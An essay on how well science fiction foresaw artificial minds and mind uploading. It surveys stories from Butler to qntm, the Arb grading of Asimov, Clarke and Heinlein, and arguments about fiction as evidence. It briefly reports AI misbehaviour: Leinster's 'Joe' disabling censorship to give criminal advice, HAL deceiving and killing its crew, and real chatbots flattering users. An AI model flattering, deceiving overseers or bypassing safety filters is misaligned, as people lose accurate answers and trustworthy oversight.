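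Butler was right that competition would drive people to improve machines and depend on them. But he gave no date and did not explain how a machine would think, since the engines he knew ran on steam. This makes his warning hard to refute. Some reviewers took it for a joke about Darwin, which Butler denied.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) credits Čapek with coining it, though he said his brother Josef had suggested it. In the play, a factory makes robots from an artificial substance that behaves like living tissue, not from metal. The inventor wanted to replicate a human being in every detail, but a younger engineer in the family removed everything a worker didn't need, such as the wish to play the violin. A scientist at the factory later gives the robots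 pain, so that they will stop damaging themselves, and makes several hundred of them more human in other ways. The robots eventually kill everyone except one builder.

Factories did fill with robots, but these are mostly mechanical arms without anything much like a mind. Čapek was wrong about what robots would be made of, since nobody has grown a worker in a vat. His engineer is more interesting because he leaves out any human drive that the work doesn't require, as Byrnes expects real engineers to do. The play doesn't make entirely clear whether the robots rebel because they have too few human feelings or because the scientist has restored some of those feelings.

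Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) comes closer to everyday life in the 2020s. Every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard that supplies broadcasts, phone calls, weather reports and answers to questions from a shared store of records. A small manufacturing fault makes one logic, Joe, try to be as useful as possible. Joe switches off the censorship on the whole network, and logics begin telling people how to rob banks and murder their wives undetected. The authorities can't shut the system down because everything depends on it. A repairman tracks Joe down and unplugs it.

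People now put questions to machines at home. Developers add filters to block dangerous answers, and some users find ways round them. Leinster also saw that a machine could do harm by being helpful, without any hostility to people. But his logics are never wrong and can invent perfect crimes on request, whereas real chatbots often make up facts. He also put the danger in a single faulty device that one man could carry down to his cellar.

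Isaac Asimov began his robot stories in 1940 with one now called "Robbie". In the version he used in *I, Robot* (1950), a family in 1998 has a robot nursemaid that understands everything a little girl says but cannot speak. A separate talking machine fills a room. When the girl asks it about "a robot like you", it breaks down because it can't process the idea that it belongs to a group. Asimov got the order wrong, since machines could hold long conversations well before people would trust a robot to look after a child.

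Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In the story, a robot on Mercury gets a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. Its makers have strengthened the third law because the robot is expensive, so it circles the selenium at the distance where the second and third laws balance. It stops circling when a man risks his life, because the first law then overrides the other two. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because disappointing them would count as harm.

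Real chatbots flatter their users too, but for a different reason. Developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate flattering answers higher. Asimov was also right that a short list of rules would misfire. But his robots cannot break the laws because their makers build these into the "positronic brain", and nobody knows how to build a concept as broad as "harm" into a real machine that securely. Asimov had literary reasons for the laws. He was tired of stories in which the robot destroys its maker, and conflicting rules made good puzzles.

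HAL 9000 appeared in 1968, in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. HAL runs a spacecraft, chats with the crew, plays chess and reads lips. It kills four of the five astronauts, and the survivor disconnects it. In Clarke's novel, HAL kills because its makers designed it to report the truth, then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the men it worked with, and it could not do both.

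A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, close to the date in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Computers took another quarter of a century to converse as well as HAL, and no crew has flown to the outer planets. A short passage in the novel has proved a better prediction than HAL's murders. In it, Clarke writes that engineers grew HAL's brain with neural networks and a learning program, and that the details of the result were far too complicated for anyone to understand. Developers now say much the same about their models. Some of the credit probably belongs to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who advised Kubrick on the film and whom Clarke names in the passage.

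### Copied minds

People disagree about who wrote the first story about uploading. A student project at Stanford (2010) credits Frederik Pohl, who is much better known than John C. Campbell, but Campbell's "The Infinite Brain", about a machine modelled on its inventor's brain, is older. Author Wars' *The Infinite Brain* lists the story in the May 1930 issue of *Science Wonder Stories*, published when Pohl was ten.

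Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" followed in 1931. Professor Jameson has arranged for a rocket to preserve his corpse in orbit. HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (55)* (2015) recounts how the Zoromes, who have moved their own brains into metal bodies, find him forty million years later and do the same for his. Seeing the lifeless Earth nearly drives him mad, until he thinks of the adventures that immortality would allow. Jameson keeps his human feelings because his own brain is transplanted, so the story tells us little about copying a brain. Readers liked him enough for Jones to publish 21 more stories. One reader, Robert Ettinger, later founded the movement to freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them.

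SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* entry includes "Ghost" (1943), by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, among its early examples. In the story, a suicidal man's despair becomes impressed on a supercomputer, which then broadcasts the feeling to others. The machine acquires a human disposition without acquiring most of the person. Kuttner and Moore wanted a ghost story with a computer in place of the haunted house, and ghosts in fiction often have only one emotion.

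In Walter M. Miller's "Izzard and the Membrane" (1951), a scientist recreates his dead wife inside a computer by describing her. The machine treats each person's consciousness as a mathematical function and uses the description to search for hers. She comes back as the woman he knew because the plot depends on their reunion. The scientist's method has the same weakness as training a language model on a diary.

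Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set in Diaspar, a billion-year-old city whose computer stores the pattern of every citizen. They live for about a thousand years, choose which memories to keep, and return to storage for many thousands more, so only about one in a hundred is alive at any time. Damien Broderick (2002), the co-editor of *Intelligence Unbound*, objected in a mailing-list post that this is "not really *uploading*" because the patterns are frozen. Nobody thinks or feels anything in storage. The citizens keep their characters from one life to the next, including a terror of leaving Diaspar, which the city's designers built into them. Only Alvin, who has never lived before, lacks this terror. Clarke needed the others to stay the same because the novel is about a society that can't change until someone new arrives. In effect, he had noticed that accurate copying would also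 preserve whatever the designers had edited in.

According to SF Encyclopedia, uploading was becoming a cliché by the 1980s. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has one of the more thoughtful versions. Case, a hacker, works with a recording of his dead teacher, McCoy Pauley, known as the Dixie Flatline. The recording has Pauley's skills, jokes and way of talking. But when Case switches it off and on again, it has forgotten their conversation, and it can keep track of events only after he connects it to extra memory. It tells him that what bothers it is that nothing does. It asks only that Case erase it when the job is over.

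Gibson therefore kept Pauley's manner but removed most of his capacity to care, which makes his scenes with Case sad. The Flatline resembles the brain models whose synapses never change, though Gibson is very unlikely to have had plasticity in mind.

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) assumes, according to Stanford's summary, that a computer program can produce human consciousness. Its characters call uploaded people "Copies". One character, Paul Durham, scans himself as an experiment. His Copy wakes, is horrified, and tries to end its own run, but finds that Durham has disabled that option because he knew what it would do. The scene is cruel because the Copy is so faithful that it reacts exactly as Durham would have.

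Elsewhere in the novel, Egan shows how two Copies respond to being able to edit themselves. A rich banker's Copy could remove his guilt over a woman he killed decades earlier, but he still suffers from it. Another Copy, Peer, lets software choose his passions at random and spends a long time happily carving table legs. Egan made his Copies start out fully human to ask which parts of themselves they would keep.

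Egan was also unusually careful about practical matters. His Copies have simplified simulated bodies and run at best seventeen times slower than ordinary people, because computing power is scarce. The Fudan simulation of 2024 was slower still. Most fiction about uploads ignores how much computing power they would need. Hanson's thousandfold speed-up is further from anything yet built than Egan's slowdown.

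SF Encyclopedia finds "a rare note of intelligent dissent" in Justina Robson's *Silver Screen* (1999). In the novel, a character longs to be uploaded, but the result combines fixed human memories with an alien machine intelligence that keeps changing.

"Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, taken in 2031 from a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo. Long after his death, companies still run enormous numbers of copies of him as workers. Most other scanned people wake in terror, but Acevedo was relaxed and hopeful on the day of his scan and knew nothing about what uploading would become, so each copy wakes up willing to help. After a few hundred hours of work the copies deteriorate and rebel, and operators start fresh ones.

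The copy keeps its human dispositions here because the companies want them. This closely resembles the case of Ruth, the accountant, except that Acevedo's owners don't need to breed obedience into him. They copied a cooperative man on a good day and keep restarting that copy. The story's date of 2031 is probably too early, since Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, but the rest of the story can't be checked yet.

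In most of these stories, the copy stays recognisably human. Apart from Egan, the writers seldom give a technical reason for this. Their reason is usually dramatic, since readers have to recognise the dead wife, the old teacher or the horrified experimenter to care what happens.

### Learning from text

Most famous fictional machines can already talk when the story opens, and their authors say little about how they learned. This is the largest gap between the stories and real machines, which became fluent by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Some writers did think of this, however.

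In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes a professor with a large frame containing every word in his language. His pupils turn handles to shuffle the words and write down any phrases that make sense. The professor has calculated the proportions in which nouns, verbs and other words occur in books. Swift was mocking useless research. The machine uses a simple statistic taken from text, though it never learns from what it produces.

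The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, then educates himself by reading *Paradise Lost* and two other books. World Literature Today calls him "a product of machine learning", which stretches the term, since he is flesh and learns much as a child would. He also wants love from the start, so that desire did not come from his reading.

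Two later examples are closer to what happened. In Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995), a writer and a scientist train a neural network called Helen on literature, mostly by reading to it, so that it can take a master's examination in English. In Charles Stross's "Lobsters" (2001), later the opening of his novel *Accelerando*, an uploaded mind says its English is odd because it learned the language by creating a huge neural network and feeding it children's television at top speed. The mind turns out to be a group of lobsters whose nervous systems researchers had scanned, and who want to get away from humans. Stross also correctly expected small animals to come before people.

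Non-fiction also came close to the idea. An article in the magazine Lightspeed suggested transcribing the 3,700 hours of conversation that Richard Nixon recorded as president and using them to simulate how he talked with other people. But the writer expected engineers to transfer knowledge through expert systems, in which programmers write down a specialist's rules.

Neither Powers nor Stross described a system that learns mainly by predicting the next word in billions of pages. Few writers of any kind expected its mixture of abilities, such as discussing grief fluently while miscounting the letters in a word. In fiction, a machine that talks like a person nearly always has a person's desires, or at least some definite desire of its own. Writers gave much less attention to the possibility that fluent talk is poor evidence of any desire.

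### Grading what three authors really predicted

Authors don't necessarily believe what they write in fiction, so counting what came true in these stories may not show how well they foresaw the future. Asimov gave a fictional family a robot nursemaid in a story set in 1998, but in a 1964 newspaper article about life in 2014, he predicted that robots would exist but be neither common nor very good. The article was far more accurate than the story. According to Big Issue, he didn't claim to be a prophet and liked to tell people about his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain but came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

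This is one reason to grade science fiction writers on their non-fiction. Holden Karnofsky gives another in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To check this, he wanted to test thoughtful people who were not famous for having been right. He searched online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, found Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and paid a group called Arb Research to grade their predictions. All three were famous for their entertaining stories, so leaving out the fiction meant testing them on something other than what had made them famous.

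Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. The researchers searched the text for predictions, by software and by hand, and dropped any that had no bearing on technology. With hired graders, they marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then counted only those that looked at least 30 years ahead.

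| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Right, as a share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky reported the first of the two percentages. Asimov impressed him, having written in 1964 that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted that people would do business from Tahiti or Bali by satellite, but also that thermonuclear factories would extract metals from the sea. Heinlein did worst, especially on the difficult predictions, where he got 1 right and 16 wrong. One of his better predictions was that by 2000 people would know a great deal about how the brain works, but not how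 matter "becomes aware of itself".

Karnofsky states his overall verdict in the title of his essay. Gavin Leech of Arb was a little less positive, writing in the abstract of *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The most detailed criticism came from the programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He pointed out that near misses are still misses, so Karnofsky shouldn't have left that category out. Leaving it out matters most in the smallest groups. Asimov scored 83% on difficult, dated predictions about technology, but he had only six of them, five of which were right. Counting the four ambiguous cases as misses would lower his score to 50%. The true figure is probably between the two, because Arb's middle category also includes statements that were too unclear to grade.

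Luu also thought that Arb had marked many vague statements as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, which couldn't have been wrong. Another was the claim that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Others were only predictions that some existing trend would continue. When Luu graded a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, he read their predictions strictly and gave them scores such as 3%, 7% and 10%. He accepted that the science fiction writers would still score well above this group after he had corrected for near misses.

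Reading predictions strictly also has drawbacks. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply mostly about Luu's treatment of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, notes that if someone in 1960 predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and it happens in 2011, the prediction is technically false but still shows insight. Arb offered $5 for each correction. Its graders had marked Heinlein's claim that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft as right because of autopilots, but Arb downgraded it after a complaint.

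There has been one small attempt to repeat the grading. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage, used language models to extract and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and seven of those received the same score. The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. The number of predictions extracted also varied between runs, from 6 to 17 for one model. The hit rate for vague prose therefore depends a good deal on how the reader counts predictions.

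The difficulty ratings have a similar problem, because the graders already knew what had happened, and a correct prediction can look obvious afterwards. Clarke also accounts for 71% of the graded predictions, and Karnofsky found many of those to be detailed points about rocketry. The study gives a rough idea of how well imaginative, well-informed people foresee technology in general, but it contains much less about artificial minds.

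### The hits that people remember

Arb's method did avoid one serious mistake by trying to count the failures as well as the successes. Luu describes how a futurist can build a reputation by citing only the successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to put in his next book, and hardly anyone will check the other 480.

The same thing happens to science fiction as a whole, even though no single author is cheating. Suppose writers have published $N$ stories about artificial minds, and each has a small chance $p$ of closely resembling some later machine by luck. Then

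$$\text{expected lucky hits}=Np, \qquad P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^N$$

If each of 5,000 stories had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the future by luck, about five would do so, and the chance of at least one match would be over 99%. These numbers are invented, but writers have certainly published thousands of stories about robots and computers. We should therefore expect the genre to include a striking match such as "A Logic Named Joe" even if none of its writors had any foresight. Leinster may have had some, but we can't tell from one story.

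People also forget the failed predictions in a successful story. They remember that Leinster put a screen in every home, but not that he made the machines' answers flawless. A fair grader would judge each claim separately and find several hits and several misses in what had seemed like one amazing prediction.

The need for drama affects which stories survive. *World Literature Today* lists many films in which the machine turns on people, from *2001* to *M3GAN*, and gives *Interstellar* as a rare example of one in which it cooperates. The magazine suggests this may be because stories depend on conflict. A helpful machine that causes no trouble makes a dull film, so the number of murderous computers in fiction is a poor guide to how many real ones would be murderous. Stories about uploads that turn into something inhuman could be scarce for a similar reason.

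Selection may even have affected Karnofsky's sample. He didn't pick his three authors for their accuracy, but a writer whose imagined futures soon looked silly might have been less likely to become one of the Big Three. Selection more obviously affected the works discussed here, since people still talk about them partly because they seem to have come true.

To score fiction's predictions more reliably, someone would have to choose the stories without regard to which predictions came true. They could take every issue of *Astounding*, the magazine that published "A Logic Named Joe", from 1940 to 1960, list each claim about thinking machines, and have people grade the claims without knowing the author or title. Leinster would still get credit for his logics, but his story would be counted alongside the forgotten ones about robots, electronic brains and telepathic computers.

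## Whether fiction can count as evidence

Even a fair count of the stories in *Astounding* would show only how often its writers turned out to be right. But someone who read "A Logic Named Joe" in the magazine in 1946 had to decide whether the story should change what he expected of machines, without knowing what the next eighty years would bring. Anyone who reads a novel about uploading today faces much the same problem.

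### Treating stories as observed cases

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to explain advanced AI, more than half his listeners first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he says that they treat a film as "an illustrative historical case", though hardly any of them take it for a prophecy. If someone suggests building a very smart AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on Alpha Centauri.

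Yudkowsky objects that authors choose events because they make a good story. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning. Bostrom said this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Yudkowsky thinks readers would go wrong even if they tried to correct for this preference, because a novelist has to pick one outcome where a forecaster would give odds on several. To show what an honest forecast would do to a story, he invents a hero whose only weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar, and a 45% chance of being a black discus.

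Starting from a story also narrows the discussion. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, which leaves out every future that resembles neither. He has made a similar mistake. In a debate about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such hardware and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about what had happened to a fictional character.

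He allows that Vinge's choice might be slight evidence of what Vinge expected. As with the digital sphinx's walking, the scene supports the claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Stories about uploading usually need a recognisable copy for dramatic reasons, so a faithful copy in a novel should hardly change anyone's mind.

### What each added detail costs

A story can also seem more believable as its author adds detail, although an added claim can't make the whole more probable. For any two claims $A$ and $B$, $P(A \text{ and } B)\le P(B)$. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky describes experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people broke this rule. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of the subjects thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers.

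Professional forecasters made the same mistake in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension. Neither group saw both versions, so nobody could notice the contradiction.

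Suppose a novelist describes a company staffed by copied minds. The plot needs at least five things to happen:

1. Someone scans a human brain in enough detail.
2. The resulting model runs and behaves like a person.
3. It keeps the temperament of the person scanned.
4. The law lets a company own it.
5. It costs less than other kinds of AI that could do the job.

If each of these has an 80% chance and none depends on the others, the chance of all five is

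$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

Each step seems likely on its own, yet the whole plot is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. The chance that the first three steps all happen is 51%. A novel with twenty details, each 95% likely to be right, would have only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

In practice, steps usually depend on one another, so a forecaster should multiply together the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. If a model that behaves like a person would almost certainly keep the original's temperament, the third figure might be 95%, and the combined probability would rise to 39%.

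An outcome can also be likely even if any one plot leading to it is unlikely. Yudkowsky points out that the forecasters were really estimating the chance that the two countries would suspend relations for any reason. If there were three independent routes to a workforce of copied minds, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%. So people can't dismiss uploading just because novels about it are full of doubtful detail. The same arithmetic applies to non-fiction, and Hanson's forecasts about the economy of emulations are more detailed than most novels.

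### Stories as long thought experiments

Philosophers often use fiction to work out what an idea would imply, without assuming that it will come true. They do the same with thought experiments, imagined cases that test a principle. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* that both draw on the ordinary human ability to imagine the future and how the past might have gone differently. But a good novel also absorbs readers until they feel part of the events. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that speculative fiction "allows for a richer exploration of philosophical positions" than a short thought experiment does.

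Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) and a paper that Bostrom published in 2003 both suggest that if people can simulate minds, we may well be living in a simulation ourselves. Bostrom argues for this with probabilities. Galouye also asks whether simulated people have souls and whether someone could fall in love with one.

De Smedt and De Cruz also interviewed a few philosophers who write fiction. One of them, David John Baker, said that Derek Parfit's imaginary cases of one person splitting into two are shocking, but that readers don't necessarily ask what such cases mean for their own lives. In John Varley's *The Ophiuchi Hotline*, the main character keeps being duplicated and feels guilty for her duplicates' crimes. Baker said fiction like this "puts you inside the thought experiment".

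Being absorbed in a story may not improve a reader's judgement. The order in which professional philosophers read three short moral cases affects their verdicts, and De Smedt and De Cruz take this as a reason to give philosophers more context. But if the order of short cases can sway experts, a novel about a likeable character could presumably sway them more. De Smedt and De Cruz also cite an experiment in which people learned invented facts from a story and then thought they had always known them. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher they interviewed, warned that readers sometimes need to set their emotions aside.

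Cory Doctorow's novel *Walkaway* shows how readers' sympathy for characters can take the place of an argument. Some of its characters die, live for a time as simulations and then get new bodies. Crooked Timber's *The Rapture of The Pretty Hip People, Actually* (2017) notes that the novel acknowledges the difficulty of saying whether a simulation is the same person, but that by the end readers are supposed to think "hooray, beloved characters are back". Readers who are fond of the characters no longer mind that the problem of identity is unsolved.

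In *Fiction and Epistemic Value*, Green (2022) separates theories on which fiction gives readers knowledge from theories on which it gives them understanding. The claim about understanding is easier to defend. In Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao* (1958), a ruler's adviser tries to create castes of warriors, engineers and merchants by giving each a specially designed language. De Smedt and De Cruz think the linguistic theory behind the plot is probably false, but they still value the novel for showing what would follow if it were true. Similarly, someone who doubts that a computer program could be conscious can learn from Egan's *Permutation City* what would follow if one could.

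The philosopher Susan Schneider used this approach in her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), which combines stories with philosophical essays. In her own chapter she discusses Robert J. Sawyer's *Mindscan*, in which a man pays to have his mind copied into an android and then finds that he is still in his old body. Schneider argues that the android is not him, and her argument does not depend on Sawyer getting the details of the scanner right.

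*Minding the Future* (2021), edited by Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi, also collects essays of this kind. One contributor asks whether the robot in the film *Ex Machina* is a person. Two others use Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries* to discuss "governor modules", devices meant to force a machine to behave ethically. The editors admit that science fiction writers may have failed to predict digital technology, but say they were among the first to see how much it might matter. A fair test of this historical claim would need to include the writers who did not see its importance.

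Writing a story may also expose gaps in a theory, and Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues that philosophers should count writing fiction as a method. For example, a novelist writing about a copy of a dead man has to decide what the copy does when the man's widow remarries, while a philosopher can simply say that the copy would have "the same character".

### Novelists and the promises of uploading

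Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks novelists are especially useful as critics of technologists. In *AI*, a chapter on artificial immortality, Cave (2020) examines how Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil present uploading. He finds that they promise boundless wish fulfilment, and assume that technology will improve exponentially and that the person will survive the procedure. He then turns to novels by Gibson, Egan, Sawyer, Doctorow and others, which raise what he calls the problems of identity, stability and substrate.

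The problem of identity is whether the upload would be the person who was scanned or only someone very like him. Technologists tend to describe the customer waking up in the machine, but in *Mindscan* he also wakes up in his original body.

Stability matters because a digital mind could be much easier to alter than a brain. Someone who could edit his own desires could satisfy all of them by wanting only what he already had. Egan's Peer comes close to this when he lets software choose his passions. Readers may wonder whether the man who wanted to be uploaded got anything he wished for.

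The problem of substrate, the material a mind runs on, includes who owns and protects the hardware. The scarcity of computing power in Egan's novel raises a problem for anyone who assumes exponential progress. Even supporters of uploading admit some dangers. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* accepts that uploaded minds would be "at constant risk of being hacked and abused".

Philosophers can raise these problems without a novel. According to The New Atlantis, Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argues that uploading would not preserve personal identity, and that people who think it would are treating the mind as separate from the body while claiming to be materialists. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, replies that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than the old philosophical puzzles about moving a person into a different body.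 Which of them is right depends on their arguments, and a novelist could write a convincing story for either view.

When Cave treats fiction as a response to technologists, fiction can show at most that they have left something out. Someone selling uploading can end the story when the customer wakes up immortal, but a novelist usually has to describe life after that. Because the novelist also decides how that life goes, a miserable upload in a novel is no better evidence of what uploading would be like than a happy one in a sales brochure.

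### "That is science fiction"

Other critics treat the link with fiction as a reason not to take the subject seriously. They mainly target the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform the world in unforeseeable ways. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, an article from around 2014, calls belief in it "a secular, SF-based belief system". Vinge, a novelist, cited stories by Greg Bear and Larry Niven in his influential 1993 paper on the singularity. The article compares this to a prophet quoting scripture. It adds that fiction writers usually skip the hard part, which is explaining how a machine becomes intelligent. Viewers of *The Terminator*, for example, learn only that the military computer "got smart".

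The New Atlantis uses similar language, calling Moravec and Kurzweil "prophets" of a "Promised Land". In the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer says he finds Yudkowsky's views about machines preposterous, along with a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Yudkowsky concluded from his mistake about Vinge's character that the issue had to be "argued in its own right", however Vinge had written it. A novel about superhuman machines is not evidence for or against their becoming real, so critics cannot dismiss the prediction by pointing out that it appears in fiction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs,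 and chain reactions work whether or not the novel influenced him.

An idea's origin can still matter if people have no other reason to believe it. Suppose someone expects machines to become conscious only because they do in every film he has seen. Once he realises that film-makers would have written about conscious machines whether or not such machines were possible, he has lost his reason, although the belief might still be true. Critics who use the origin of the singularity idea against it therefore have to show that its supporters have no better arguments.

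They would also have to get the history right. Vinge himself credited the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. Samuel Butler suggested in an 1863 newspaper letter that people were creating their own successors, though it is hard to tell how serious he was. He put a similar idea into *Erewhon* nine years later.

The Popular Science article does offer better evidence, including the failed forecasts of AI researchers. Herbert Simon announced in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence "within thirty years," but that period ended in 2023 without the transformation he described. The article also attributes to him a later limit of 2030, which has not yet passed. These forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when such machines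 will arrive.

Later evidence counts against the article's other main argument. The article quotes Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, saying of AI research that "We're just building better and better specialized systems". A single language model can now write poetry, fix computer programs and answer questions about law, partly because developers used far more computing power, an approach the article dismissed. Naam's claim was reasonable at the time, and the fact that he writes science fiction has no bearing on whether it was right.

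Critics also tend to combine the claim that uploading is possible with the claim that it will happen soon. *Mind uploading and continuity* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) accepts that a mind could in principle be copied, but rejects the "rapture of the nerds", the hope of being uploaded within a decade or two. It puts the necessary understanding of the brain several decades to centuries away. Missed deadlines support these doubts about timing but are weak evidence about whether copying is possible.

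Supporters sometimes make the opposite mistake. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a UNESCO report on brain technology that says developments many people thought "were science fiction only a few years ago" have already arrived. Some have, but people sixty years ago could also have called flying cars science fiction, and would have been right to doubt that everyone would soon own one.

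### When researchers read novels

If researchers take their aims from fiction, a match between a story and a later machine may show that the story influenced them rather than that its author predicted the machine. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that stories have inspired AI researchers as well as the public, and calls Asimov "a tutelary figure for many an AI researcher".

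Minsky is probably the clearest case of fiction influencing a researcher. He recalled that reading Asimov's "Runaround" in 1942, at fourteen, started him thinking about how minds might work, and that he never stopped. He later co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT and advised Kubrick on *2001*. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has said that seeing that film as a boy helped interest him in intelligent machines.

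There are similar cases among people interested in copied or superhuman minds. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded Carboncopies, has traced his interest in uploading to reading Clarke's *The City and the Stars* as a teenager. Yudkowsky has written that he settled on his life's work at about sixteen, after reading a remark by Vinge about superhuman intelligence. The remark was an author's comment in a book of Vinge's stories, not part of the fiction.

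Researchers can take warnings as well as aims from stories. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1964 about the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend, and about "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it because their son has died. The danger of magic, Wiener said, is that it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. The tale makes the warning memorable, but whether the warning is sound depends on how such machines work. The same is true of Byrnes's example of an AI rewarded for its bank balance.

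These cases rely mostly on what people remembered decades later, and many children who loved Asimov went into other fields. Minsky and another MIT researcher, Joel Moses, also grew up with a family tradition that they were descended from the rabbi who made the golem, but doubted it had much influence on them. Surveys of the public are no more conclusive. Thornton and colleagues report that familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval of uploading in a 2018 study, and that Thornton found the same in 2020. The stories may have persuaded people, or people who already liked the idea may have looked for stories about it.

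Even a moderate amount of influence would make a successful prediction much less impressive. Let $c$ be the chance that readers build a machine because they read about it, and $q$ the chance that it would have appeared anyway. If readers who try to build it always succeed, then

$$P(\text{match})=c+(1-c)\,q$$

Suppose $q$ is 50% for an author with real foresight and 5% for one who is guessing. Without influence, a match is ten times as likely for the author with foresight. If $c$ is 60%, the chances become 80% and 62%, so a match is only about 1.3 times as likely for the author with foresight. These numbers are invented, but they show why a prediction that its own readers helped to fulfil is not independent confirmation.

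Writers also learn from researchers, which creates the same problem in reverse. If Clarke got HAL's neural networks from Minsky, they can't count as separate support for what AI researchers already expected. Musa Giuliano reports that even the golem seems to have become a servant and a danger as attitudes to science changed, having been neither in the earliest versions.

Fiction's influence can explain why people build a certain kind of machine more easily than it can explain how the machine behaves. Reading Clarke may help explain why Koene wants to copy brains, but it can't make a copied brain keep its owner's fears. If a faithful emulation turned out to be as timid as the person scanned, the match with fiction would be fairly independent of the novels that inspired the project. It would be much less independent if the team had expected a familiar, human character and kept adjusting the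 model until they got one.

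## Standards for judging predictions about artificial minds

Readers have to decide how far to believe a prediction about copied brains before anyone can check it, whether it comes from a novelist, a philosopher or the head of a laboratory. Arb Research graded old predictions by three science fiction writers, but such grading is possible only once the outcomes are known. Philosophers and forecasters have suggested several ways to test a prediction in advance, each of which detects only some mistakes.

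### State the premises and the defeaters

Chalmers sets out his predictions as numbered arguments and says what could block them. His emulation argument supports the first premise of a longer one about the singularity. In the longer argument, AI is roughly as intelligent as humans, AI+ is more intelligent, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no defeater gets in the way:

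1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries too.

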